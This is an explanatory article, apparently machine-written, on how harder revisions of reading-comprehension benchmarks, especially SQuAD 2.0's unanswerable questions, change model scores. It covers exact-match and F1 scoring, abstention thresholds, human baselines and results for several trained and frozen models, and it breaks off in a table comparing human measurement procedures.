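# How Harder Revisions of Reading-Comprehension Benchmarks Change Model Scores, and What the Drops Show About Progress

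## What is a reading-comprehension benchmark, and what changes when it is revised?

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a standard test of how well a computer program, called a system or a model, answers questions about a text. Each item pairs a passage, often a single paragraph, with a question and one or more reference answers that people supplied. The model receives the passage and the question and returns an answer, which a scoring script compares with the references. The model's score is its average over thousands of items, and researchers use these scores to compare models and track progress.

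When the best systems approach the maximum score on a benchmark, its makers sometimes release a revision, a new version that keeps the family name but changes the questions, answers, texts or scoring. Scores often fall as a result. In a well-known case, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced version 2.0 of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which added questions whose answers are not in the passage. A system design that had scored 86 on the previous version scored 66 on the new one. What such a drop shows about machines' reading ability depends on what changed between the two versions.

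### Passages, questions and spans

In SQuAD the passage is a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer to an answerable question is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in that paragraph. Stanford's course handout *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021) gives the example of a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question of why he was returned to the town of Gospic. The answer is "not having a residence permit". The system selects this span from the paragraph rather than writing its own answer. SQuAD provides no list of options, and a 100-word passage contains 5,050 spans. Other benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or sentences with a missing word.

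The makers divide the items into three parts. A system learns from the training set, which contains both questions and answers. Its developers use the development set, which is also public, to compare designs and adjust settings. The official score comes from the test set, which is secret in SQuAD. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) describes how teams upload their program to an online platform, where the organisers run it on questions that the teams never see. This makes it harder to tune a system to the test, and leaves the organisers with working programs that they can run on other questions. Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and researchers use them to test general-purpose language models directly.

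A leaderboard ranks submitted systems by their test scores. SQuAD's leaderboard also lists a human baseline, which is the score that people obtain under a stated procedure. Readers commonly treat this baseline as the score a system has to reach.

### Exact match and token F1

SQuAD has two scores. For both, the official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, first converts the answer and the reference to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) then gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise.

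Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, or tokens. Precision P is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference. Recall R is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "New York" and the system returns "New York City", the strings differ, so exact match is 0. Two of the three words in the answer occur in the reference, so precision (P) is 2/3. Both words of the reference occur in the answer, so recall (R) is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. If a question has several reference answers, the script scores the system's answer against each and keeps the best result, so adding "New York City" as a second reference would raise both exact match and F1 to 1. Papers report each score averaged over all questions and multiplied by 100.

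Neither score accounts for meaning. If the reference answer is "New York", the wrong answer "New Jersey" gets an F1 of 0.5 because one of its two words matches. A correct answer that shares no words with any reference gets zero on both scores.

### The first SQuAD

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* to be a large dataset with questions written by people. Earlier reading tests with human-written questions were too small to train the models of the time, which needed a lot of data, and the large tests were generated automatically, for example by blanking out a name in a news summary. They ranked English Wikipedia articles by how prominently other articles link to them and drew 536 at random from the top 10,000, which yielded 23,215 paragraphs.

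Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the 107,785 questions. They earned $9 an hour and had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answer to each. The instructions encouraged hard questions in the worker's own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph, so that a system could not succeed just by finding the sentence with the same wording. The team assigned whole articles to the training (80%), development (10%) and test (10%) sets, so no test article appears in the other two sets.

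The researchers also labelled 192 development questions by hand according to what answering them required. In 64.1%, the question had a different grammatical structure from the sentence containing the answer, and in 33.3%, the question used a synonym for wording in that sentence. Only 13.6% required combining several sentences. In 6.1%, the researchers disagreed with the crowdworker's answer or found that the question had no unique answer, so even the first version's answer key was imperfect.

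For every development and test question, the team collected at least two more answers from other workers. These served as extra references and supplied the human baseline, which the researchers calculated by scoring the second answer to each question against the others, as they would a model's answer. Human performance on the test set was 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. Most of the missing points come from differences in how much text workers marked, rather than from misreading. For example, one worker marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", a mismatch that scores zero on exact match and 0.67 on F1.

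A logistic regression model scored 51.0 F1, 36 points below the human score, while a simple word-overlap method scored about 20. Logistic regression is a statistical method that here weighs many features of a candidate answer, such as its length, its grammatical role and the words it shares with the question. The model picked the correct sentence 79.3% of the time and lost much of its score in choosing where the answer began and ended, so the gap to the human score doesn't measure understanding alone. Its designers also limited it to spans that form a grammatical unit, which ruled out 22.7% of the correct answers in the development set.

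The reported human score on SQuAD has also varied. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, reported 91.2 F1, which is still the figure on the version 1.1 leaderboard. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival benchmark, used a different method and reported 80.7 for people on SQuAD.

### What a revision can alter

A benchmark is informative only while it separates good systems from bad ones. Rajpurkar repeated an older maxim of question-answering research that nobody learns anything from a task so easy that all systems do well or so hard that all do badly. By 2018 the best systems had passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1, so its makers had reason to change the test. Stanford tells visitors to the SQuAD website to expect the dataset to evolve.

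SQuAD 2.0 is one example of a revised benchmark. In a recent example, *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) revises MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, mainly to repair errors. The two revisions cover six kinds of change.

- The questions. SQuAD 2.0 brought in 53,775 new ones, all unanswerable. Zhang reworded 38 existing questions, many because the document supported two readings and the key accepted only one.
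- The answer key. Zhang changed the recorded answer in 64 cases. In one, the key gave the change in a company's return allowance as 60.3% although the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the correct figure was −60.3%.
- The source texts. The SQuAD test set shrank from 46 articles to 28, because the makers removed those for which they had no unanswerable questions. Zhang dropped one document of 135 after finding that the distributed file was not the one the questions were about.
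- The scoring rule. In SQuAD 2.0 a system can abstain, that is, return "no answer" instead of a span. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earns 1 under both EM and F1, and any other response earns 0. Zhang replaced string comparison, which had marked 1358000 wrong against 1,358,000, with a language model that judges whether the two answers mean the same.
- The training data. SQuAD's training set grew from 87,599 examples to 130,319, a third of them unanswerable.
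- The human yardstick. For SQuAD 2.0 the makers took a majority vote over several people's answers, where the earlier baseline had used a single answer.

Some of these changes can raise scores. Zhang reports that the same system scores higher under the new MMLongBench-Doc metric than under the old, and warns against comparing results across the two versions. The change in training data also affects what "the same system" means. The SQuAD score fell from 86 to 66 for one design trained separately on each version's training set. Testing one model on both versions without retraining it would instead measure how well skills learned for the old test carry over to the new one.

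A revision can change one component and keep the rest the same. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) repeated the SQuAD collection procedure almost exactly, with the same instructions, interface and inflation-adjusted pay, but took the passages from newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews. When scores on those sets differ from scores on a new Wikipedia set collected in the same way, the text is the likely cause. Most revisions change several components at once, so the cause of a score difference can't be inferred as directly.

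### Three readings of a drop

A lower score may mean that the test became harder, requiring the same skill but demanding more of it. But a question is difficult only for a particular group of readers or models, as the first SQuAD experiments showed. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured how much the grammar of each question differed from that of the sentence containing its answer. For example, "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" differs very little from "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." As the difference grew, the logistic regression model did worse, while human scores stayed level. The type of answer also affected the model more than people. The model scored 72.1 F1 when the answer was a date and 31.2 when it was a verb phrase, a gap of 41 points, while the gap for people was under 12. A revision with fewer dates and more verb phrases would therefore have been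 much harder for that model but only slightly harder for people.

The mismatch has persisted in far stronger models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared over 20 language models with students on four sets of exam questions, including 793 Cambridge reading questions whose difficulty for students was known from real test sittings. Questions that were hard for students were often trivial for the models. The models' estimates of how hard each question was for students had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulties, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the models' own errors matched student difficulty even less closely. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines a dataset's difficulty as its difficulty for a particular family of models, which it denotes by V.

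A lower score may also mean that the test now measures something else. A system that always returns a span scores zero on every unanswerable question. Such questions made up 48.9% of the SQuAD 2.0 test set, so this system could not score above 51.1 even if it got every answerable question right. Knowing when to abstain may well be part of reading, but the old test did not measure it. If this explains a drop, scores on the old kind of question should stay about the same when researchers report them separately.

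A score may drop on a revised benchmark because the old score overstated ability. If the paragraph for a "when" question contains only one date, a system can return that date without understanding the sentence around it. Repeated use of one test set can also inflate scores, since researchers keep the designs that happen to do well on it. New questions collected in the old way would expose tuning to the test set, but the date shortcut would still work on them. Exposing the shortcut requires questions written so that it fails.

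Miller and colleagues put part of this into a formula. Let L be a system's average loss, which rises as its score falls. S is the old set of test questions and D the whole population of questions from which it came; S′ and D′ are the new set and its population. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of tuning to the old test set. The middle one is the distribution gap, the effect of moving to a different population of questions. The last reflects chance in sampling the new set and is usually small: on the fresh Wikipedia questions, the margin of error averaged ±0.6 F1 points. The middle bracket is zero if the new questions come from the old population, so any sizeable drop then suggests tuning. A typical revision changes the population, and the middle bracket then combines the effects of harder questions,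 newly tested skills and shortcuts that no longer work. The formula also assumes that the loss is computed the same way throughout, so the effect of any change in the scoring rule must be removed before the three brackets can be interpreted.

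## How far did scores fall when SQuAD gained unanswerable questions?

In SQuAD 1.1 the paragraph always contained the answer, so a system could pick the span that seemed most related to the question without checking whether the text supported it. Rajpurkar and colleagues removed this guarantee in SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions. Among the designs they tested, the largest drop was from 86 to 66 F1. Later designs lost far less, and models not trained on either version behaved differently from both groups.

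### Writing the unanswerable questions

A question that has nothing to do with its paragraph is easy to reject, because the two share few words. The makers therefore required every new question to concern the paragraph's topic and mention people, places or things from it. They also required the paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer, a span of the type the question asks for. For "What company was founded in 1992?", the paragraph should name a company. Otherwise a system could abstain just because it found no company to return.

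A paragraph from the article on the Endangered Species Act illustrates both requirements. It lists conservation measures that preceded the act, including a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and adds that these later laws met little opposition. One question is "Which laws faced significant opposition?" The plausible wrong answer is "later laws", which has the right type and comes from the sentence about opposition, even though those laws met little of it. Another question is about the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give. The plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", the name of a different measure.

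Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions for $10.50 an hour. Each task covered a whole SQuAD article, with up to five questions and a recommended seven minutes per paragraph. The interface displayed the existing answerable questions as inspiration, so that the new ones would resemble them. A tutorial showed how to make an answerable question unanswerable. It took the question "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" and replaced the organisation with "the local government". The paragraph mentions local government but gives no definition from it, so the new question has no answer. Workers then highlighted the plausible wrong answer, in this case the UN programme's definition.

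These spans did mislead systems. When the strongest of the first systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question in the development set, its answer exactly matched the worker's plausible span 54.9% of the time. When people made the same kind of error, their answers matched the span 46.4% of the time.

The makers combined the new questions with the old ones and kept each article in the same part of the dataset as before.

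| Part of the dataset | Questions in SQuAD 1.1 | Questions in SQuAD 2.0 | Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 87,599 | 130,319 | 43,498 |
| Development | 10,570 | 11,873 | 5,945 |
| Test | 9,533 | 8,862 | 4,332 |

The SQuAD 2.0 test set has 4,530 answerable questions, compared with 9,533 in the SQuAD 1.1 test set. SQuAD 2.0 leaves out some whole articles, as well as all questions by workers who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, since many such workers had misunderstood the task and given up. This filter applied to the old questions as well as the new. A score on only the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 is therefore not quite comparable to a SQuAD 1.1 score.

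Unanswerable questions are also rarer in the training set than in the development and test sets, where they make up about half, because only 285 of the 442 training articles received any. A system that learns from the training set how often to abstain will tend to abstain too rarely on the test.

### The first results

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three existing designs. BiDAF-No-Answer is a variant of BiDAF, a 2016 neural network that compares each word of the question with each word of the paragraph, then estimates how likely each paragraph word is to begin or end the answer. DocQA adds a step that compares the words of the paragraph with one another. The third, DocQA + ELMo, adds ELMo, a method that uses a language model trained on ordinary text to represent each word according to its context.

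In the SQuAD 2.0 versions, each network also estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable, and abstains when it exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each system its highest F1 on the development set. Using this threshold worked slightly better than returning the most probable response, possibly because the training set had a different mix of questions.

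| Design | EM on 1.1 | EM on 2.0 | F1 on 1.1 | F1 on 2.0 | Drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 68.0 | 59.2 | 77.3 | 62.1 | 15.2 |
| DocQA | 72.1 | 59.3 | 81.0 | 62.3 | 18.7 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 78.6 | 63.4 | 85.8 | 66.3 | 19.5 |

Systems that scored higher on SQuAD 1.1 lost more points on SQuAD 2.0. DocQA led BiDAF by 3.7 F1 points on the old version and by 0.2 on the new one, so most of its advantage at finding answers did not carry over. Weak systems' scores also had less room to fall, since a program that leaves every question unanswered scores 48.9 on the new test set.

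Ho, Zhou and He (2021) repeated part of the comparison in *When to Fold'em*. They trained BiDAF four times on each version with different settings, and their best runs reached 76.3 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 61.2 on SQuAD 2.0. The drop of 15.1 points is almost the same as the original one. The settings mattered more than the version, since the worst run on SQuAD 1.1 scored 50.2, 26 points below the best. Their model must have abstained on many SQuAD 2.0 questions, because a system that always returns a span scores at most about 50 on that version. This rules out their suggestion that BiDAF did badly on SQuAD 2.0 because it always returns a span.

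### Two trained models behind each pair of scores

Other teams had already reported the SQuAD 1.1 scores in the table, for models with "analogous" designs that were trained only on answerable questions. The SQuAD 2.0 models were trained to abstain using the new training set, and the best of them still scored 19.5 points below its SQuAD 1.1 counterpart.

Retraining was necessary because a model trained only on answerable questions does not learn to abstain. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, describes the same problem in systems that answer questions about pictures. If every training example has an answer, the system will always produce one, even for a nonsensical question. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) treats models trained on the two versions of SQuAD as different models. It tests the SQuAD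 1.1 models only on answerable questions because their training included no unanswerable ones.

Without retraining, the DocQA + ELMo model from SQuAD 1.1 might have lost about 42 points on the new test, more than twice the drop after retraining. This estimate assumes that the model would keep its score of 85.8 on the 51.1% of questions that are answerable and score zero on the rest, for a total of 0.511 × 85.8, or about 44. It also assumes that the answerable questions are as hard as the full SQuAD 1.1 test set.

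### Later systems lost less

The first designs predated SQuAD 2.0, and developers soon produced others. Stanford's SQuAD leaderboard lists test scores for both versions, and several teams entered a system under the same name on each. The table below gives F1 scores for single models and leaves out ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained models to score higher.

| System | Entry on 2.0 | F1 on 1.1 | F1 on 2.0 | Drop |
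|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA + ELMo | May 2018 | 85.8 | 66.3 | 19.5 |
| BiDAF++ | September 2018 | 84.9 | 68.9 | 16.0 |
| nlnet | September 2018 | 90.1 | 77.1 | 13.0 |
| BERT | November 2018 | 91.8 | 83.1 | 8.7 |
| XLNet | May 2019 | 95.1 | 89.1 | 6.0 |
| SpanBERT | July 2019 | 94.6 | 88.7 | 5.9 |
| LUKE | April 2020 | 95.4 | 90.2 | 5.2 |

The drop shrank from more than 19 points to about 5 in under two years. BiDAF++ scored slightly below DocQA + ELMo on the old version but 2.6 points above it on the new one. BERT and the systems listed after it train first on large amounts of ordinary text, then on SQuAD.

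Two entries with the same name may differ in more than their training data, because teams could add components for abstaining or tune their system longer for one version. The size of the drop also depends on which entries are compared. The table uses May 2019 scores on both versions for XLNet, from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, but its developers submitted a better SQuAD 2.0 result of 90.7 that November. Pairing the November result with the May SQuAD 1.1 score would reduce the drop from 6.0 to 4.4 points.

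A more controlled comparison comes from four systems that Facebook's laboratory and the University of Washington entered on both leaderboards in July 2019. The team's copy of the original BERT scored 91.3 on SQuAD 1.1 and 83.3 on SQuAD 2.0, a drop of 8.0 points. A better-tuned BERT scored 92.6 and 85.9, and a variant called BERT-1seq scored 93.3 and 86.6; both drops were 6.7 points. The drop for SpanBERT, the team's new model, was 5.9 points. The drop thus shrank with better training as well as with new designs.

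No fixed number of points converts a SQuAD 1.1 score into a SQuAD 2.0 score. Subtracting DocQA + ELMo's 19.5-point drop from LUKE's SQuAD 1.1 score of 95.4 would predict 75.9 on SQuAD 2.0, which is 14 points too low. This is partly because strong systems had little room left to improve on SQuAD 1.1. From DocQA + ELMo to LUKE, scores rose by 9.6 points on SQuAD 1.1 and by 23.9 on SQuAD 2.0.

The pattern looks steadier when measured by points missed out of 100. DocQA + ELMo missed 14.2 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 33.7 on SQuAD 2.0, or 2.4 times as many. LUKE missed 4.6 and 9.8, or 2.1 times as many. Apart from BiDAF-No-Answer, at 1.7, every system in the table has a ratio between 2.1 and 2.4. Whether the extra difficulty of SQuAD 2.0 shrank or stayed nearly constant therefore depends partly on whether one subtracts the scores or takes the ratio of points missed.

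### A frozen model: ChatGPT

Researchers can also test general-purpose language models on both versions of SQuAD without training them on it first. Bahak, Taheri and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Question Answering System*.

| Score | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 44.4 | 18.1 |
| F1 | 67 | 56 |
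| Precision | 62 | 54 |
| Recall | 87 | 65 |

The model's score fell 26 points in exact match but only 11 in F1. Bahak and colleagues attribute the decline to unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway. Their procedure makes it hard to know how much of the decline those answers caused.

The researchers used the same frozen model for both versions of SQuAD but changed the prompt. For SQuAD 1.1, they gave the model the paragraph and the question and told it to "say only the answer without saying the full sentence". For SQuAD 2.0, they first asked whether the paragraph contained the answer and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. They then used the earlier prompt to ask for the answer only if the model had replied "Yes". This let the model abstain, but it also added a source of error, because a model that wrongly replied "No" to an answerable question was never asked for the answer.

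Bahak and colleagues report inconsistent figures for SQuAD 2.0, the version with unanswerable questions. They write that a two-step prompt improved the results, but their table gives it an F1 of 37, compared with 67 for a single-step prompt. The single-step row has the same precision, recall and F1 as their SQuAD 1.1 results, which suggests a labelling error. Neither number matches the 56 they report elsewhere for SQuAD 2.0.

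Their treatment of abstentions is also unclear. They say in one place that they evaluated only questions whose answers are in the text, but in another they blame the unanswerable questions for the lower scores. The results also suggest that they didn't follow the official scoring. Under the official rule, exact match and F1 are identical on every unanswerable question, so any gap between the two averages must come from the answerable ones. The gap on SQuAD 2.0 is 38 points. If half the questions were unanswerable, the gap on the answerable half would be about 76 points, compared with 23 on SQuAD 1.1, which is implausible because the final prompt was the same. The exact match of 18.1 is also far below the score of about 50 that a program would get by always abstaining. The ChatGPT figures are therefore weak evidence of how much harder SQuAD 2.0 is.

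### How strict matching affects untrained models

Even on SQuAD 1.1, the exact-match score of 44.4 understates how often ChatGPT found the answer. With a recall of 87 and a precision of 62, it usually included the reference words but added many others. Systems trained on SQuAD learn how much text the crowdworkers usually marked. LUKE's exact match is only 5 points below its F1, whereas ChatGPT's is 23 points below. Bahak and colleagues say they removed punctuation, special characters, spaces and capitals before comparing answers, but they do not mention articles, which the official script also removes. If they left the articles in, "the Denver Broncos" would not have matched "Denver Broncos".

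Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, found the same pattern on SQuAD 2.0 with a single prompt that told models to reply "unanswerable" when the paragraph had no answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 46.5 EM and 59.6 F1 over all questions, and 49.1 EM on the unanswerable ones. These figures imply about 44 EM and 70 F1 on the answerable questions, close to ChatGPT's results on SQuAD 1.1. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored much higher on the unanswerable questions, at 81.6, but only 57.1 EM overall because its answers often included extra text. Some Llama models also explained why a question had no answer instead of replying with the single word requested. Fischer and colleagues automatically removed part of the extra text, which greatly improved the Llama models' scores.

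F1 is less sensitive to extra words, and *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports F1 for a frozen model, FLAN, on both versions. FLAN has 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and its developers trained it to follow written instructions on other kinds of task. Averaged over several prompt wordings, it scored 79.5 on SQuAD 1.1 and 40.9 on SQuAD 2.0. The wording changed either score by only a couple of points. A model that scored 79.5 on answerable questions and never abstained would get about 40 on SQuAD 2.0, so FLAN probably abstained correctly very rarely. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised its SQuAD 1.1 score to 82.1 but left its SQuAD 2.0 score almost unchanged at 40.8.

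This drop of almost 39 points is close to the 42 estimated above for a frozen DocQA + ELMo, but it is not typical of all frozen models. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions without training them on the dataset. The researchers used an automatically optimised prompt and required a fixed output format, with an empty pair of brackets for abstaining. Claude scored 85.2 EM and Gemini 86.7.

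The unanswerable questions raised the average scores of both Claude and Gemini. Claude correctly abstained on 91.5% of them but matched a reference answer on only 78.9% of the answerable questions, which come from SQuAD 1.1. Gemini's figures were 88.7% and 84.6%. Exact matching partly explains the lower scores on answerable questions. Of Claude's 1,053 failures on these questions, 888 were answers that didn't match any reference, but a separate language model judged about a third of those to have essentially the same meaning as one.

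## How much of the drop comes from scoring and from the human yardstick?

DocQA + ELMo scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, where all the questions were answerable. It scored 66.3 on the SQuAD 2.0 test, where almost half the questions were unanswerable and those were scored differently. Human performance was also measured differently on the two versions. The change in scoring affects the system's 19.5-point drop, and both changes affect the gap between the system and people, which grew from 5.4 points to 23.2.

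### Splitting the score by type of question

On a test that mixes the two kinds of question,

overall F1 = p·A + (1 − p)·N

where p is the share of questions that are answerable, A is the average F1 on those questions, and N is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains. Partial credit plays no part in N.

The SQuAD 2.0 test set has 8,862 questions, 4,332 of them unanswerable, so p is 4,530 / 8,862, or 0.511, and 1 − p is 0.489. If DocQA + ELMo had found answers exactly as well as on SQuAD 1.1, the answerable questions would have contributed 0.511 × 85.8, or 43.9, of its 66.3 points. The other 22.4 points would have come from unanswerable questions, which implies an N of 22.4 / 0.489, or about 46. The table compares this case with others.

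| Behaviour | A | N | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains, A unchanged from SQuAD 1.1 | 85.8 | 0 | 43.9 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 100 | 48.9 |
| DocQA + ELMo, if A stayed at 85.8 | 85.8 | 46 | 66.3 |
| DocQA + ELMo, if A fell to 75 | 75 | 57 | 66.3 |
| DocQA + ELMo, if A fell to 65 | 65 | 68 | 66.3 |

The last three rows have the same overall score, so that score can't show how well the system did on either kind of question. N is at least 46 unless the system became better at finding answers. The true value is probably higher, because a system that learns to abstain also abstains on some answerable questions.

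### False abstentions

A false abstention is a "no answer" response to a question whose answer is in the paragraph. It scores zero even if the system located the right span, so false abstentions lower A.

Wrong abstentions arise partly from how these networks compute probabilities. The network scores every span and "no answer", then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If every span gets a low score, the probability of "no answer" rises, even when the best span is correct. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a conflict between finding an answer and detecting that there is none, since too high a span score also makes the system less likely to abstain when it should.

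The Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, a network trained on SQuAD 2.0 with ELMo added, scored 73.7 F1 on the development set. Adding a verifier, a second network that compares the question with the sentence containing the proposed answer, raised the score to 74.8. All the development questions were also sorted by outcome, with an answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference exactly.

| Outcome | Reader alone | Reader with verifier |
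|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct answer | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Answerable, system abstained | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Unanswerable, system abstained | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Unanswerable, system answered | 9.9% | 10.3% |

The reader alone abstained on 80% of the unanswerable questions and 26% of the answerable ones. With an N of 80 and an overall F1 of 73.7, the formula gives an A of about 67.

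Yet Hu and colleagues report an F1 of 86.8 for the same reader on answerable questions. They must have scored the span the reader would return if it could not abstain, because with an A of 86.8 and an N of 80, the overall score would have been 83.5 rather than 73.7.

False abstentions explain the difference between 86.8 and 67. The reader could still find answers about as well as on SQuAD 1.1, where Hu and colleagues report a score of 86.6, possibly with different settings. Its overall score was 13.1 points lower than the 86.8 it got when it had to answer. False abstentions account for 9.8 of those points, or three quarters. The other 3.3 reflect its lower success rate on unanswerable questions, 80% compared with 86.8. The verifier's gain also came from the answerable questions, since it reduced false abstentions but also slightly reduced correct abstentions.

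Sun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *U-Net*, found a similar pattern with another network. It scored just under 86 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 74.0 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, but 84.8 on finding answers when abstaining was not part of the task. The network reached 85.1 when trained only to find spans, so learning to abstain as well lowered its answer-finding score by 0.3 points. Wrong decisions about when to abstain caused a much larger loss.

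Rajpurkar and colleagues published only overall scores for DocQA + ELMo. If false abstentions reduced its A by the same proportion as they did for Hu and colleagues' reader, A would have been about 66. The formula then gives an N of about 66 too, well above the minimum of 46.

### How the threshold trades one score for the other

A system abstains when its estimated probability that a question is unanswerable exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it never abstains, and DocQA + ELMo with its old A would score 43.9. With a threshold of 0, it always abstains and scores 48.9. Between these extremes, lowering the threshold raises N and reduces A, and the overall score is highest where the gains and losses balance. *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes the same trade-off in a much stronger system, which scored 90.9 F1 on the development set.

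A short calculation shows roughly where the best threshold should be. Let q be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and let s be the F1, between 0 and 1, that the system can expect from its best span if the question is answerable. Abstaining earns q on average, and answering earns (1 − q)·s. Abstaining is therefore better when

q > s / (1 + s)

When s is 0.85, the threshold is 0.46. It is slightly below one half because a correct decision to answer scores only 0.85 on average, while a correct abstention scores 1.

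The systems' own probabilities also need adjusting, because the odds that a question is unanswerable are about 1 to 2 in the training set and 1 to 1 in the development set. A system that has learned the training odds will underestimate q on the development set, and doubling the odds of each estimate corrects for this. An estimate of 0.30 has odds of 0.43, which double to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. The system should therefore abstain once its own estimate passes about 0.30.

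Sun and colleagues compared scores at different thresholds and chose almost the same value. Their system abstained when the estimated probability of "unanswerable" exceeded 0.3, which they report as 0.7 because their scale is reversed, with 0 meaning that the system answers everything. At the default of 0.5, its F1 was similar on answerable and unanswerable questions. Moving to 0.7 lowered the score on answerable questions, raised it on unanswerable ones, and improved the overall score only slightly. Two systems with the same overall score can thus have quite different values of A and N just because their developers set the threshold differently. The calculation is idealised, since it assumes accurate probabilities and the same s for every question.

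Threshold tuning also prevents very low scores. One available setting is to abstain on every question, and this scores 50.1 on the development set. A system whose developers choose the best threshold on that set can't score lower there, and it is unlikely to score much below 48.9 on the test set. A model without a tuned threshold can score lower, as FLAN did with 40.9.

### A higher floor

A system that never answers scores 48.9 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set and zero on SQuAD 1.1. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported in 2016 that random guessing scored only 4.3 F1 on the original test set. The revision raised the baseline from near zero to almost half of the maximum score. DocQA + ELMo scored 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, which is 17.4 points above the new baseline and 23.2 below the human score.

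One way to take the floor into account is to express each score as a share of the distance from the floor to the human score:

(F1 − floor) / (human F1 − floor)

On SQuAD 2.0, DocQA + ELMo covers 43% of the distance from the floor to the human score, or (66.3 − 48.9) / (89.5 − 48.9). On SQuAD 1.1, where the floor is zero and the human score is 91.2, it covers 94%.

| System | Share of the distance on SQuAD 1.1 | Share of the distance on SQuAD 2.0 |
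|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 85% | 33% |
| DocQA | 89% | 33% |
| DocQA + ELMo | 94% | 43% |
| BERT | 101% | 84% |
| LUKE | 105% | 102% |

The raw scores understate how far the first systems fell. BiDAF-No-Answer, the weakest, lost fewer points because it started closer to the new, higher floor, which makes it look more robust than the others. It started 28.4 points above that floor and lost 15.2, while DocQA + ELMo started 36.9 points above it and lost 19.5, so each lost slightly more than half of its margin.

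The scoring rule need not lower scores. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested this indirectly in 2018. They kept the articles and answerable questions of the SQuAD 2.0 development set, replaced the unanswerable questions with about the same proportion of computer-generated ones, and retrained the systems on matching data. DocQA + ELMo scored 67.6 on the original set with human-written unanswerable questions, but 83.0 with one method of generating them and 89.6 with another. The 89.6 is higher than its score on SQuAD 1.1. Credit for abstaining can therefore raise a score when unanswerable questions are easy to recognise, and most of the drop on SQuAD 2.0 depends on their being hard to recognise.

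### Fewer articles

The answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are not a random sample of the questions in the earlier version. The makers dropped 18 of the 46 test articles and 13 of the 48 development articles, and removed questions by workers who wrote only a few on an article.

This filter probably had little effect on the old questions. In the training set, which kept all 442 articles, the number of answerable questions fell by less than 1%, from 87,599 to 86,821. If the filter removed a similarly small share of the test set, nearly all of the 5,003 answerable questions missing from the test set belonged to the 18 dropped articles. Those articles would have had about 278 questions each, compared with 162 for the articles that remained.

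Dropping articles could change A even for a system that never abstains, but the development-set results suggest that any such effect explains little of the 19.5-point fall. When they had to answer, Hu and colleagues' reader scored 86.8 on the remaining answerable questions and Sun and colleagues' network scored 84.8, both within about a point of their SQuAD 1.1 scores. These comparisons aren't exact, because the networks' training also differed.

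### Two ways of measuring people

The gap between DocQA + ELMo and the human score grew by 17.8 points, as the system's score fell by 19.5 points and the human score by 1.7. The small human decline is hard to interpret because the makers changed both the questions and the procedure.

| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the human response | One worker's answer | Majority vote over 4.8 answers on average |
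| Recommended time per question | 24 seconds | 1 minute |
| Hourly pay | $9 | $10.50 |
| Human exact match | 82.3 | 86.8 |
| Human F1 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

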